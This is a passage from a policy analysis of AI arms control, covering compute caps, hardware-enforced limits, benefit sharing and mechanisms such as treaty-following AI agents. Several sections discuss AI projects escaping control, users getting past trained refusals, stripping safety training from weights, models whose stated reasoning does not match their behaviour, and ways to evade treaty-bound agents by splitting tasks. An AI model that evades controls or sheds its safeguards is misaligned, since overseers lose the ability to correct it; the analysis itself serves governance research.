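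A limit on training runs mainly eases the fear of loss of control. A rival that fears dominance should care more about how many chips the leader holds, because a leader with five times as many chips can run five times as many copies of the same system. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that this advantage would remain even under a perfect capability cap. They think tracking the chip supply chain would be enough to enforce a cap on total compute. A capability cap would need tests that work even when the developer is trying to cheat, which they expect to be very difficult to build.

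Automated research matters most to a rival that fears a sudden jump in the leader's abilities, and it is also the hardest thing to check. The same model on the same chips can switch from repairing a bank's software to designing its own successor. Scher and colleagues say verifying that nobody is training a new system is much easier than verifying that an existing one isn't doing forbidden research. In August 2025 they thought existing systems were probably not capable enough for this to matter much, but that judgement becomes less reliable with each new model.

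Caps also restrict harmless work. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains that almost all technology has both military and civilian uses, and that states want to limit weapons without giving up the valuable civilian ones. A cap on chips is fairly easy to check but affects hospitals as well as armies. A ban on particular AI capabilities would do less harm to civilians, but inspectors would have to look much more closely.

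### Five units against one

Suppose the leader holds 5 units of compute and the rival holds 1, and both expect the gap to be 20 to 2 next year if they agree on nothing. They could freeze their holdings, set an equal ceiling of 5, or both cut to 1. Suppose also that a project using 5 units has a 10% chance of escaping its makers' control, and a project using 1 unit has a 1% chance. (All these figures are invented.)

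| Cap | Leader to rival | Rival's share of compute | Chance that at least one project escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 5 to 1 | 17% | 11% |
| Equal ceiling, once the rival reaches it | 5 to 5 | 50% | 19% |
| Equal cut | 1 to 1 | 50% | 2% |

The freeze suits the leader best, because the leader keeps its advantage and no longer has to pay for a race. The rival is better off than it would be at 20 to 2, but it has to accept being the weaker party for as long as the agreement lasts.

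The equal ceiling appeals to a rival that fears dominance, but only if it can get the chips. If the other side's export controls keep the rival at 1 unit, the ceiling has the same effect as a freeze. If the rival catches up, there are two large projects instead of one, which is the worst result for anyone who fears loss of control. The leader would also have given up its lead without becoming any safer.

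The equal cut eases both fears, but the leader has to give up four fifths of its compute. The two might not stay equal for long, because the leader would keep its engineers and factories and could probably rebuild faster.

Cheating also brings a larger advantage under a low cap. One hidden unit turns 5 to 5 into 6 to 5, but it turns 1 to 1 into 2 to 1. Coe and Vaynman (2019) make the same point about nuclear weapons in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Limiting a state to a hundred warheads takes less monitoring than limiting it to none, because a few hidden warheads would change the balance less under the higher limit. The cap that would reassure the rival most therefore also needs the closest inspection.

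### How a fixed cap wears away

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at a fixed cap two years after the states signed would match one that used nine times as many operations at the time of signing. If the improvement were sixfold a year, it would match one that used 36 times as many.

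The threefold estimate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Their range for the halving time, about five to fourteen months, implies that efficiency improved by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. In early 2025, Amodei guessed that the yearly improvement was about fourfold. A sixfold improvement is slightly above Ho and colleagues' range, but AI systems that speed up research could make it realistic.

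| Improvement per year | What a fixed cap buys after two years | Time until it buys ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.3 times as much | 3.9 years |
| 3 times | 9 times | 2.1 years |
| 4 times | 16 times | 1.7 years |
| 5.3 times | 28 times | 1.4 years |
| 6 times | 36 times | 1.3 years |

Progress is also uneven. According to Ho and colleagues, one invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the number of operations needed by a factor of 7.2, roughly two years of ordinary progress. Governments would have time to renegotiate a cap that eroded steadily, but an invention like that might come without warning.

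If both states learn the new methods, they stay equal, but their systems become harder to control. If only the leader has them, a year of secret threefold progress turns an equal ceiling of 5 to 5 into the equivalent of 15 to 5, although inspectors would still count 5 to 5. A freeze is also likely to favour the leader more over time, because Aarne and Petrie note that AI systems already seem to speed up the search for better methods, and a state with more compute can put more of it into that search.

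The two states could lower the cap to a third of its level each year to offset threefold annual progress. But they would also have to lower the number of chips that may go unmonitored in one group. Scher and colleagues at MIRI set that limit at 16 chips. It would fall to about 5 after one year, about 2 after two years, and less than one after three. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which the MIRI researchers consider wrong and perhaps impossible.

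Their draft therefore restricts research as well. States would ban or supervise work on better training methods, more efficient AI chips, and ways of spreading training over many small sites. The researchers admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Enforcement would rely on interviews, checks on where former AI researchers now work, and American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations. The researchers estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of. These measures might catch a large secret programme, but the researchers concede that work on a new approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers.

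### The thresholds in the draft treaty

The draft treaty measures chips against Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that cost roughly $30,000 in 2025. Its training limits use powers of ten, so 10²⁴ operations means a 1 followed by 24 zeros.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
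| Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Inspectors from the United States and China must both approve it in writing |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Holding the equivalent of more than 16 H100s in one group | Allowed only at declared and monitored sites |

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with an unmonitored group of chips that size could therefore do a small training run easily, but would need much longer to finish a banned one.

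The cap would ban training any new model from scratch with more than 10²⁴ operations. Between 50 and 100 models had passed that threshold by mid-2025, and states could keep using them. A council, initially only the United States and China, would run the agreement, and either country could veto a lasting change to the thresholds. A state would have to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing, twice what the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required.

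For a rival that fears dominance, the draft's main attraction is that nobody would get superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan gives up the American lead in AI. But the plan doesn't make the two states equal, because the leader could keep five times as many chips and use them all to run existing models. The council could limit yearly chip production but would not have to.

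Other proposals set similar thresholds but would let a joint laboratory exceed them. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Bilge would give a joint laboratory all models above 10²³ operations, while Miotti and Wasil would give the Multinational AGI Consortium those above 10²⁴. Both would again raise the question of who guards the laboratory. The similarity of these thresholds is weak evidence that they are right, since Scher and colleagues describe their own as guesses. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), took some of its principles from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties.

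### Limits built into the chips

Much of the checking could happen inside the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a second processor to each AI chip, in a tamper-resistant casing. This processor could give outsiders proof of what the chip had been doing, and could stop the chip from taking part in a training run above the agreed number of operations.

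If the processors only report, the other states have to respond when someone breaks the cap. If the processors enforce it, all or most parties must sign any rule change electronically, so no state can suddenly drop the cap. Aarne and Petrie note that a state with its own chip factories could still leave gradually by making chips without the processors, but others would have time to react. The same hardware might also hold locks that bind the leading state after it has won.

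Each state would worry that the other had built a secret weakness into the device. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two processors in each chip, one made by each side, and locking the chip if their answers differ. They would also closely inspect a random sample of finished chips, perhaps one in a thousand. If someone had tampered with 1,000 chips, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one, and with 5,000 the chance would be over 99%. As with training records, sampling works only against large violations. It could detect the thousands of altered chips needed to break a compute cap, but it would probably miss a single altered chip, which might be enough to steal a model.

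Scher and colleagues expect that chip security strong enough to withstand a hostile state would take two to five more years to develop. Adding devices to existing chips might take another one or two years, and somebody would have to find those chips first.

### Counting chips and finding hidden sites

In principle, accounting for compute is simple. Inspectors add up the chips that factories have made, subtract those destroyed and those at declared sites, and look for the rest. A few companies make most of the parts. Taiwan's TSMC produces about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch firm ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. But China is building its own supply chain, and older sales records may be incomplete. If factories had made 10 million chips and the records were wrong by 1%, 100,000 chips could be missing even if no one had cheated.

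Large data centres are easier to find because they use so much power. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can detect the transmission lines and waste heat. A state might disguise a data centre as an aluminium smelter, which uses a similar amount of electricity, so Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting all smelters too. They expect intelligence services to find sites with 10,000 chips, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

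Small sites could still break the draft treaty's cap. On the assumptions behind the two-year figure for 16 chips, 1,000 chips would reach the banned 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days, and 100 chips in about four months. Satellites therefore can't enforce the cap without sales records, informers and inspections. A rival that fears dominance can tolerate more uncertainty, because a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would not give the leader dominance. It should worry about a hidden site with 10,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁶ operations in four months.

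The draft lets states request inspections of suspicious sites, with access within 24 hours and at most 20 inspections a year in any country. But the council has to agree unanimously, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Blocking one would look suspicious but would give the state time to move the chips.

The essay on observability in AI Frontiers objects, more basically, that chips, computing power and data centres are poor measures of progress towards superintelligence. Better algorithms, new designs and more efficient use of data may matter just as much, and inspectors can't see them from outside. Its main example of hidden progress is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that surprised American officials in January 2025 because it needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors.

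R1 is weaker evidence against relying on a compute cap than against relying on ordinary spying. Scher and colleagues estimate that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times their limit, so inspectors enforcing the cap could have stopped it without understanding its methods. But the next surprising system might need less compute than the cap allows, and counting chips will reassure the rival less if dangerous systems can be built with fewer of them.

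### A cap that fixed an inferior place

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, one of Chadefaux's examples of bargaining over power, was in effect a freeze. It allowed the United States, Britain and Japan battleship fleets in the ratio 5 to 5 to 3. Japan had asked for 70% of the American total and got 60%, partly because American codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions to its delegates and knew the lowest ratio they could accept. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made it easier for Japan to defend its home waters with a smaller fleet.

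The treaty's critics tended to overlook that an open race would probably have left Japan with much less than 60%, because the American economy was so much larger. Similarly, a rival with 1 unit of compute to the leader's 5 may be better off than one with 2 units to the leader's 20.

But many Japanese naval officers hated the ratio because it visibly marked Japan as inferior. After a second treaty extended the limits to smaller warships in 1930, a nationalist fatally shot the prime minister who had backed it. In 1934 Japan demanded the same ceiling for every major navy instead of a freeze on their relative sizes. The United States and Britain refused because they had to defend several oceans, while Japan could concentrate its fleet in one. That December Japan gave notice that it would leave, and the limits ended two years later.

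The Washington Naval Treaty's caps restrained battleship building for about fourteen years, while competition continued in weapons they didn't cover. A cap on chips could push competition into algorithms in the same way. Japan gave notice before withdrawing, as the treaty required, and battleships took years to build, so the other parties had time to respond. Whether an AI cap would give as much time depends on how quickly the leader or the rival could use the chips it already had.

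### When inspection reveals too much

States could check the naval limits without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman quote a British Admiralty paper that called inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships and measuring their guns, because spies could see what the shipyards were building. Talks on limiting armies and aircraft failed. Civilian factories could switch to making warplanes, so only close inspection would have revealed cheating, and Britain feared inspectors would discover how few weapons it had in store.

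Coe and Vaynman conclude that monitoring under an arms agreement must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather attack than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

Suppose the leader would gain 30 by secretly exceeding the cap and lose 20 if caught. Inspections must then catch at least 60% of violations. The rival values the agreement at 25, but inspections also teach it how to sabotage the leader's sites. Sabotage is worth 20 to it when inspections catch 60% of violations, and 35 when they catch 80%. If its value rises evenly in between, it reaches 25 at about 67%. An agreement can therefore work only if inspections catch between 60% and 67%. If the leader's gain from cheating were 45, they would have to catch at least 69%, and no agreement would be possible. (These figures are invented, and Coe and Vaynman's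 own model is more general.)

Verifying a cap on chips would require less intrusive inspection than verifying a cap on abilities. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on making nuclear explosive material, which takes a few large plants, with a ban on turning it into bombs, which a state could do at almost any military base. Large groups of chips resemble the plants, and research on algorithms resembles the work on bombs. To check algorithms, inspectors would have to see the leader's most valuable secrets.

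Even a list of chip sites is useful to a saboteur. Scher and colleagues want states to gather their chips into fewer places, partly because those places would be easier to disable if someone broke the agreement. That would reassure the rival, but the leader would in effect be giving it a list of targets.

Better measuring devices can ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy. In the 1980s, American negotiators demanded inspections of Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time, then realised they could not accept the same in return. The final treaty on intermediate-range missiles used a sensor at a factory gate that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was banned, without revealing the design of the others. A chip that reported only whether it was within the cap would work in much the same way.

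Neutral inspectors are another possibility, but they need protection from both sides' spies. Coe and Vaynman describe how American intelligence penetrated the international teams that searched Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections because it feared they would help Washington overthrow Saddam Hussein. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003. If, to protect its secrets, an AI leader refused to open a data centre, a nervous rival could likewise mistake the refusal for a sign of guilt.

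### Why a leader would accept a cap

According to an essay in War on the Rocks, American leaders have generally favoured arms control when they thought it would give the United States an advantage. A freeze at 5 to 1 would give it one. The leader would give up the chance of a larger lead in exchange for a guaranteed one, which makes sense if it expects the rival to catch up. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would draw level in only about six months, so the American lead may be less secure than it looks.

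A leader is much less likely to accept an equal cut, but it might do so out of fear. If it thinks its own project may escape control, the cut makes the leader safer too, and the rival also has to stop. It might also accept the cut to avoid war. In the earlier bargaining example, the leader did better by limiting its own growth than by fighting. This argument depends on how serious the rival's threat is. A leader that expects sabotage to fail, or to delay it by no more than a few weeks, has little reason to give up four fifths of its compute.

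Aarne and Petrie expect a state that is behind to want guarantees that preserve the balance of power, such as caps. They expect the leader to much prefer promising that its AI won't threaten other states' sovereignty, for example by undermining their nuclear deterrents, and keeping the rest of its lead. The rival has good reason to refuse, because by the time someone invents a weapon that the promise doesn't cover, the rival may be too far behind to demand anything.

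Domestic politics could also make arms control possible. In her 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, as summarised by New Books Network, Jane Vaynman argues that a change of leader or social unrest can do this by creating uncertainty about an adversary. For AI, however, Scher and colleagues wrote that as of mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough about superintelligence to stop. They suggest smaller steps first, such as annual confidential reports on the most powerful systems and the locations of the largest data centres. Such reports would be a small concession for the leader, and a later cap would need the same information.

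## Sharing the benefits of advanced AI

A leader that won't accept a cap can still offer the rival part of what its AI produces. The leader gives up less this way than under a cap, because it keeps its lead. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between sharing the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and the money that AI earns.

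Most writing on benefit-sharing is about countries with little AI of their own. *International Agreements on AI Safety* treats benefit-sharing as a reason for these countries to sign a treaty. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an international body that would acquire or develop AI systems for people whom developers neglect, and suggests more speculatively that such a body could make competition between states less dangerous. Sharing with a rival that has an advanced AI industry is harder. In January 2025, the developers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did not offer them in China or Russia, so even ordinary access would have been a concession. Dennis and colleagues, who do consider sharing with a competitor, write that if the United States became extremely dominant, it might offer restricted benefits to reassure other powers that their basic economic and security interests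 were safe.

### What the leader could take back

The table starts with the shares that the leader could stop most easily. "Security" here means the rival's ability to resist or deter the leader.

| What the leader shares | How it could stop | What the rival would keep | What the share adds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models on the leader's servers | Close the accounts within hours | Work already done | Income, and some security while access lasts |
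| Yearly payments | Skip the next one | Money it holds outside the leader's reach | Income |
| Shares in AI companies | Freeze or confiscate them by law | Dividends already paid | Income |
| Medicines and other products | Stop deliveries | Stocks, and anything its factories can copy | Health and income |
| Chips on the rival's soil | Refuse repairs and newer chips | Working chips, for some years | Income and security |
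| Copies of model weights | It can't | The model, permanently | Income and security |

Shares in companies depend on the leader's courts and banks, even though they look more permanent than yearly payments. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and any government with assets abroad could see how quickly they did it.

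Even if the leader can't take back what it has shared, the share can also lose value as the leader grows. Suppose the leader gives the rival chips equal to 20% of its own compute and then doubles its own every year. Without new deliveries, the rival's chips equal 2.5% of the leader's compute after three years. Model weights don't wear out, but the model falls behind newer ones, and a rival without enough chips can't run many copies of it. Dennis and colleagues similarly argue that each of the resources that go into AI is worth much less without the others. To give the rival lasting security, a share would have to include both weights and chips, with regular replacements for both.

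### Why income may not calm the rival

Sharing income with a rival does not reduce the leader's power to harm it. The leader could pay generously for ten years and then attack, and the payments would stop just when the rival needed help.

Suppose the leader promises payments worth B. The rival receives them only if the leader keeps control of its AI and doesn't turn on the rival, so in the earlier expression the payments lower the rival's expected loss by (1 − q) × (1 − h) × B. A share that the rival would keep even if the leader turned on it lowers D, the loss from being subjugated. The table uses the earlier figures (q = 0.1, C = 100, D = 80, K = 30) to show what the rival would need before it preferred to wait.

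| Chance that the leader turns on the rival (h) | Payments would have to be worth | Or D would have to fall from 80 to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 74 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 44 |
| 0.7 | 113 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 498 | 25 |

Payments can persuade a rival to wait if it is only slightly too worried to do so otherwise. A rival that is almost sure of being subjugated would need a payment of about five times the worst loss it could suffer, because it hardly expects to receive the money. Protection that the leader can't remove would still work, but it would have to prevent about two thirds of the harm, and money can do little for a country that has lost its independence.

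A better argument for sharing income comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025). It points to evidence that rising incomes make war less likely, and argues that people become more careful about losing a large part of what they have as they get richer. A richer rival would then have more to lose from a conflict, which raises K. But this probably takes years, and the leader may not have that long.

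Sharing benefits can worsen a rival's fear of dominance. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that plans around shared benefits is more vulnerable if the leader withdraws them than if it had never received them, and that a powerful state could threaten withdrawal to extract concessions. For example, a rival that ran its hospitals on the leader's models would give the leader a new way to pressure it.

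### A deal before anyone has won

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China make a binding agreement while neither knows which will reach superintelligence first. The country that got there first would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that both could agree because a state would value a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources more than a 20% chance of all of it.

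Each side does better with a guaranteed share equal to its chance of winning than with a gamble for everything, provided that each extra slice is worth less than the one before. For example, if the value of a share is its square root, everything is worth 1 and a quarter is worth 0.5. For a side with a 20% chance of winning, a guaranteed 20% is then worth √0.2, or about 0.447, while the gamble is worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. For the other side, with an 80% chance, a guaranteed 80% is worth about 0.894, while the gamble is worth 0.8.

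A side whose chance of winning is p will accept any guaranteed share larger than p², because the square root of that share is then larger than p. The two sides' minimum shares set the range on which they could agree.

| Rival's chance of winning | Smallest share the rival would accept | Largest share the leader would give |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 20% | 4% | 36% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 9.75% |
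| 0% | 0% | 0% |

The leader would give less as its victory becomes more certain, and once it feels sure of winning, it has little reason to sign. The rival should therefore press for a deal early.

MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that whoever wins the race will have a reason to break the deal. Suppose the two agreed that the leader would get 80% and the rival 20%. If the leader won, keeping the deal would be worth 0.894 to it and taking everything would be worth 1. If the rival won against the odds, keeping the deal would be worth only 0.447 to it, and it could more than double that by cheating. The commitment problem therefore remains, though it is mild for the leader. A penalty worth 0.106, about a tenth of the value of the whole prize, would be enough to deter the leader from cheating, provided someone could still impose it.

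The square root describes the value of wealth better than the value of power. A fifth of the world's medicines could keep a whole population healthy, but a fifth of the world's military strength may not protect a state from the one that holds the rest. If a state needed 30% to be safe, a guaranteed 20% might be worth almost nothing to it, and it would rather gamble. A leader that wants dominance for its own sake might likewise value 80% at far less than 0.8 and refuse the deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that a smaller share of a much larger total can be worth more than victory in a costly contest. If cooperation made the world economy ten times larger, 20% of it would be twice the size of today's economy. This gives a rival that wants wealth a strong reason to cooperate, but does little to reassure one that fears for its safety.

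OpenAI's history shows a milder version of the problem. Dennis and colleagues discuss a proposal called the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. OpenAI had a similar rule that capped its investors' returns and directed the rest to its non-profit parent. In October 2025, when large profits had become easier to imagine and the company needed investors, it replaced the cap with ordinary shares. The non-profit kept about a quarter of the company, but the people bound by the promise had been able to renegotiate it.

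### The suspension of June 2026

A government can quickly end foreign access to a model, as the United States did in June 2026. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order included foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, and it came with no specific explanation of the security concern. Anthropic shut both models down for all customers.

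Fable 5 was the public version, with safeguards against uses such as hacking, and Mythos 5 was the same model with some of those safeguards removed. Officials believed that users could get round Fable's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the warning came from Amazon. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that other public models could find the same software flaws. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) reports that lawyers questioned whether export controls could regulate access to a model at all, but the models stayed offline in the meantime.

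Two weeks later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again. On 30 June he lifted the remaining restrictions on both models. Frenkel and Swanson report in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

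The government was worried about misuse, there is no sign that it wanted to extract anything from foreign countries, and it reversed itself within eighteen days. Even so, the episode would do little to reassure a rival offered access to American models. The order applied to allies as well as adversaries, and Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that European officials resented their new dependence on Washington. It also reports that American officials had objected to an earlier release of Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. If a South Korean company's ties to China were a problem, a Chinese ministry could hardly count on uninterrupted service.

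More encouragingly, the suspension also hurt the leader's own economy, because Anthropic did not try to separate its customers by nationality and American users lost access too. A shared service would be harder to withdraw if the leader could not cut off others without cutting itself off. But Lutnick's partial release gave Americans access first, so a determined government could probably separate users by nationality.

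An agreement on access could require long notice before any suspension, list the permitted reasons for one, and let a neutral panel settle disputes. Those terms would help against an official's hasty decision, but much less against a government that had decided to subjugate the rival.

### Promises to share atomic energy

The Baruch Plan, the American atomic proposal that the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946, failed partly over who had to give up what first. It was also an offer to share benefits, since it would have given an international authority the job of promoting peaceful uses of atomic energy. The American report behind the plan recommended spreading the authority's plants among many countries, so that if one state seized the plants on its soil, the others would still have plants on theirs. Each country's share would have been hard to take back,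 and it would have added to the country's security as well as its income.

The Soviet Union had other reasons to doubt the offer. It would have had to let foreign inspectors survey its uranium, and the authority would have answered to a United Nations in which most members voted with Washington. Little more than two weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll. Stalin was already building his own bomb, so he could expect to get much of what the plan offered even if he refused it.

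Britain's experience the same summer was worse, because Britain was an ally that had helped to build the bomb. In September 1944 President Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had secretly agreed in writing that the two countries would keep cooperating fully after the war. Hardly anyone in Congress knew about the agreement, and in August 1946 Congress passed a law that forbade American officials to share atomic secrets with any other country. Britain built its own bomb, and close cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb. A rival would be wise to insist that the leader's legislature publicly approve any share.

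*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) examines a more successful nuclear bargain as a possible model for AI. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them. Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all members to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for that purpose.

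Much of this happened. Countries such as Japan and South Korea built large nuclear industries with foreign help, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has run many projects in medicine, farming and training. Suppliers shared far less of the technology for enrichment and reprocessing, which can produce reactor fuel or bomb material. In 1974 India, which had not signed the treaty, exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor supplied by Canada. The reactor used American heavy water, and India had promised to use both only for peaceful purposes. The main suppliers then formed a group that restricted sensitive exports, even to treaty members.

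Many developing countries consider those restrictions a breach of Article IV. The suppliers answer that the article protects only peaceful activity, and the exposure in 2002 of Iran's secret enrichment plant strengthened their case. In 2008 the same suppliers agreed to let India buy civilian nuclear technology, although it had never joined the treaty and had built bombs. This made the treaty look like a poor bargain to some members. Article IV set no quantities or deadlines, so governments could argue for decades about whether anyone had broken it.

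The suppliers shared electricity and medicine fairly freely but held back the technology that would have added most to other states' military power. A leader in AI would probably do the same. A rival that fears dominance would then receive the benefits that do least for its security.

The Atomic Energy Agency later made supplies somewhat more reliable. Since 2019 it has stored 90 tonnes of reactor-grade uranium in Kazakhstan, roughly enough to fill one large reactor. It can sell this uranium to a member that loses its normal supply through no fault of its own. Governments could keep a similar reserve of chips, or a working copy of a model, in a neutral country. The reserve would need regular replacement to stay useful, and its host would have to resist pressure from the country leading in AI.

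### Sharing the danger as well

The main objection to sharing AI capabilities is that it also spreads the ability to do harm. Dennis and colleagues worry that more people could use advanced systems to build biological weapons or attack computer networks. Having more developers near the frontier may also increase the pressure to skip safety tests. In some models of competition, sharing technology can start a race, because a state that was too far behind to compete now has a chance of winning. Sharing income has the opposite effect if the rival trusts the arrangement, because the rival then has less to lose if it loses the race.

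They propose keeping the model on the developer's servers, limiting what users can do with it and watching for abuse. This is sensible for safety, but the safest ways to share are mostly also the easiest to withdraw, and Washington ended this kind of arrangement in an afternoon. Keeping the model on the developer's servers would also let the leader read the rival's questions.

The danger of sharing depends on the recipient and on what is shared. China already trains advanced models, so giving its government a copy of an American one would add less danger than publishing it for everyone. It would still add some, because the copy could leak or the government could remove the safeguards. Sharing chips allows more control, since inspectors can monitor how a data centre uses them. Sharing cash or medicines spreads almost no dangerous capability, although money can buy chips.

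Some forms of help would make the rival safer without creating much new danger. Dennis and colleagues note that the United States shares satellite-tracking data with China to prevent collisions in orbit, despite the lack of trust between them. The leader could similarly tell the rival about software flaws that its AI finds in the rival's hospitals, banks and power grids. Once the rival had repaired a flaw, the leader could not undo the repair. Sharing the flaws would also respond directly to one of Chen Yixin's complaints about American models. But the leader's spies would want to keep the most useful flaws for themselves, and the rival could not tell which ones they had withheld.

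## Devices that bind the leader after it has won

In the hardest case for the rival, the leader refuses a cap, reaches superintelligence first and can take back anything it shares. The rival can then rely only on something the leader set up beforehand that still works against a state with a decisive strategic advantage. This could be a foreclosure guarantee, which is a step taken now that makes a later hostile act impossible, or a penalty that follows a hostile act without anyone having to risk imposing it.

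Patell and Guest describe four such devices and call all of them speculative except the rules for AI models. They think the United States is very unlikely to give up so much of its sovereignty today and aren't sure it should.

| Device | What the leader sets up | What triggers it | What the leader loses | How the leader could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the model | Training that makes its AI respect other states' sovereignty | A request to violate it | The AI's help | Retrain the model |
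| Escrow | Chips or other assets in a country it doesn't control | An attack on the rival | The assets | Seize them, or grow too rich to miss them |
| Defence-only weapons | Weapons that stay locked unless someone attacks | An attempt to strike first | The use of those weapons | Fake an attack, or keep other weapons |
| Automatic loss | Locks on data centres, weapons or financial systems | Sensors that detect a first strike | Those assets, for a time or for good | Blind the sensors, or build replacements |

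### Rules that a model follows

The United States has pledged to respect other states' sovereignty, for example in the UN Charter. Patell and Guest suggest writing the same principle into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how an AI system should behave. If training worked perfectly, the system would refuse a president's request to help subjugate another country.

Users regularly get models to do things that developers trained them to refuse. The leader wouldn't need to trick the model, because anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo this kind of training. The rival would therefore have to know that the model had the rule in the first place and that nobody had removed it since. Patell and Guest still see some value in a rule that officials could get around. The government could audit any removal, let very few people use models without the rule, and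 change the rule only through a public process. Those steps would make removing the rule harder and somewhat embarrassing, but they would not stop a determined government.

The leader could instead build systems that lack dangerous abilities, such as designing new weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. These abilities tend to develop along with general ability, so the leader would have to remove them deliberately, perhaps with help from the hardware that enforces caps. Even then, its engineers could use the system's harmless discoveries to make weapons. A better battery, for example, would also improve military drones. Banning all research with possible military uses would deprive the leader of much of what it wanted from AI.

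### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

A more detailed proposal binds AI agents to the text of a particular treaty. It builds on work by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, who want agents to be loyal to the people they work for but to refuse to break the law for them. As *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains, the idea comes from the law on human agents, who must obey the law whatever their employer wants. Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, extend it to states. Before accepting a goal or taking a step, an agent would work through a routine like this:

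1. It looks for treaty provisions that the goal or step might breach.
2. It works out what those provisions could mean under the agreed rules of interpretation.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other international law or the rulings of a body set up by the treaty, and ranks the possible readings.
4. It estimates the chance of a breach and compares it with the legal risk that the parties have agreed to accept.
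5. If the risk is too high, it refuses, and it may suggest a lawful alternative.

Such agents matter to a rival that fears dominance because subjugating a country has always needed the cooperation of many people, some of whom refuse, talk to journalists or worry about prosecution. Maas and Olasunkanmi note that agents that are loyal but indifferent to law lack these restraints, and they cite experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat far more often than people did. Agents that followed a treaty would restore some of that resistance. They would also protect the leader, because if an agent broke the treaty unasked, the rival would probably assume the leader had ordered it.

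The legal skill this requires is improving. Researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, a mock international court for law students, and the judges gave them average to superior scores, although they found the legal analysis weak. But the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis pressed models on how they had identified rules of customary law, and found that the models had described the correct method without applying it. An agent's written reasoning is therefore poor evidence of how it reached its decision. *Mind The Gap* (2026) also questions the assumption that an agent can reflect on a legal problem and then decide to refuse.

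A leader could get round the treaty by giving the work to a department whose agents the treaty doesn't cover, a loophole that Maas and Olasunkanmi recognise. It could also divide the plan into small tasks that each seem harmless. If the parties accept a 5% risk of a breach, an agent asked only to map a foreign power grid might put the risk at 1% and go ahead, and so might forty others with similar tasks.

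The leader could also claim self-defence. Patell and Guest note that the United States partly justified its 2025 strikes on Iran as helping to defend another country, and that a state could excuse trampling in the same way. An agent would have to judge such a claim from information the leader supplies.

### Chips and other hostages

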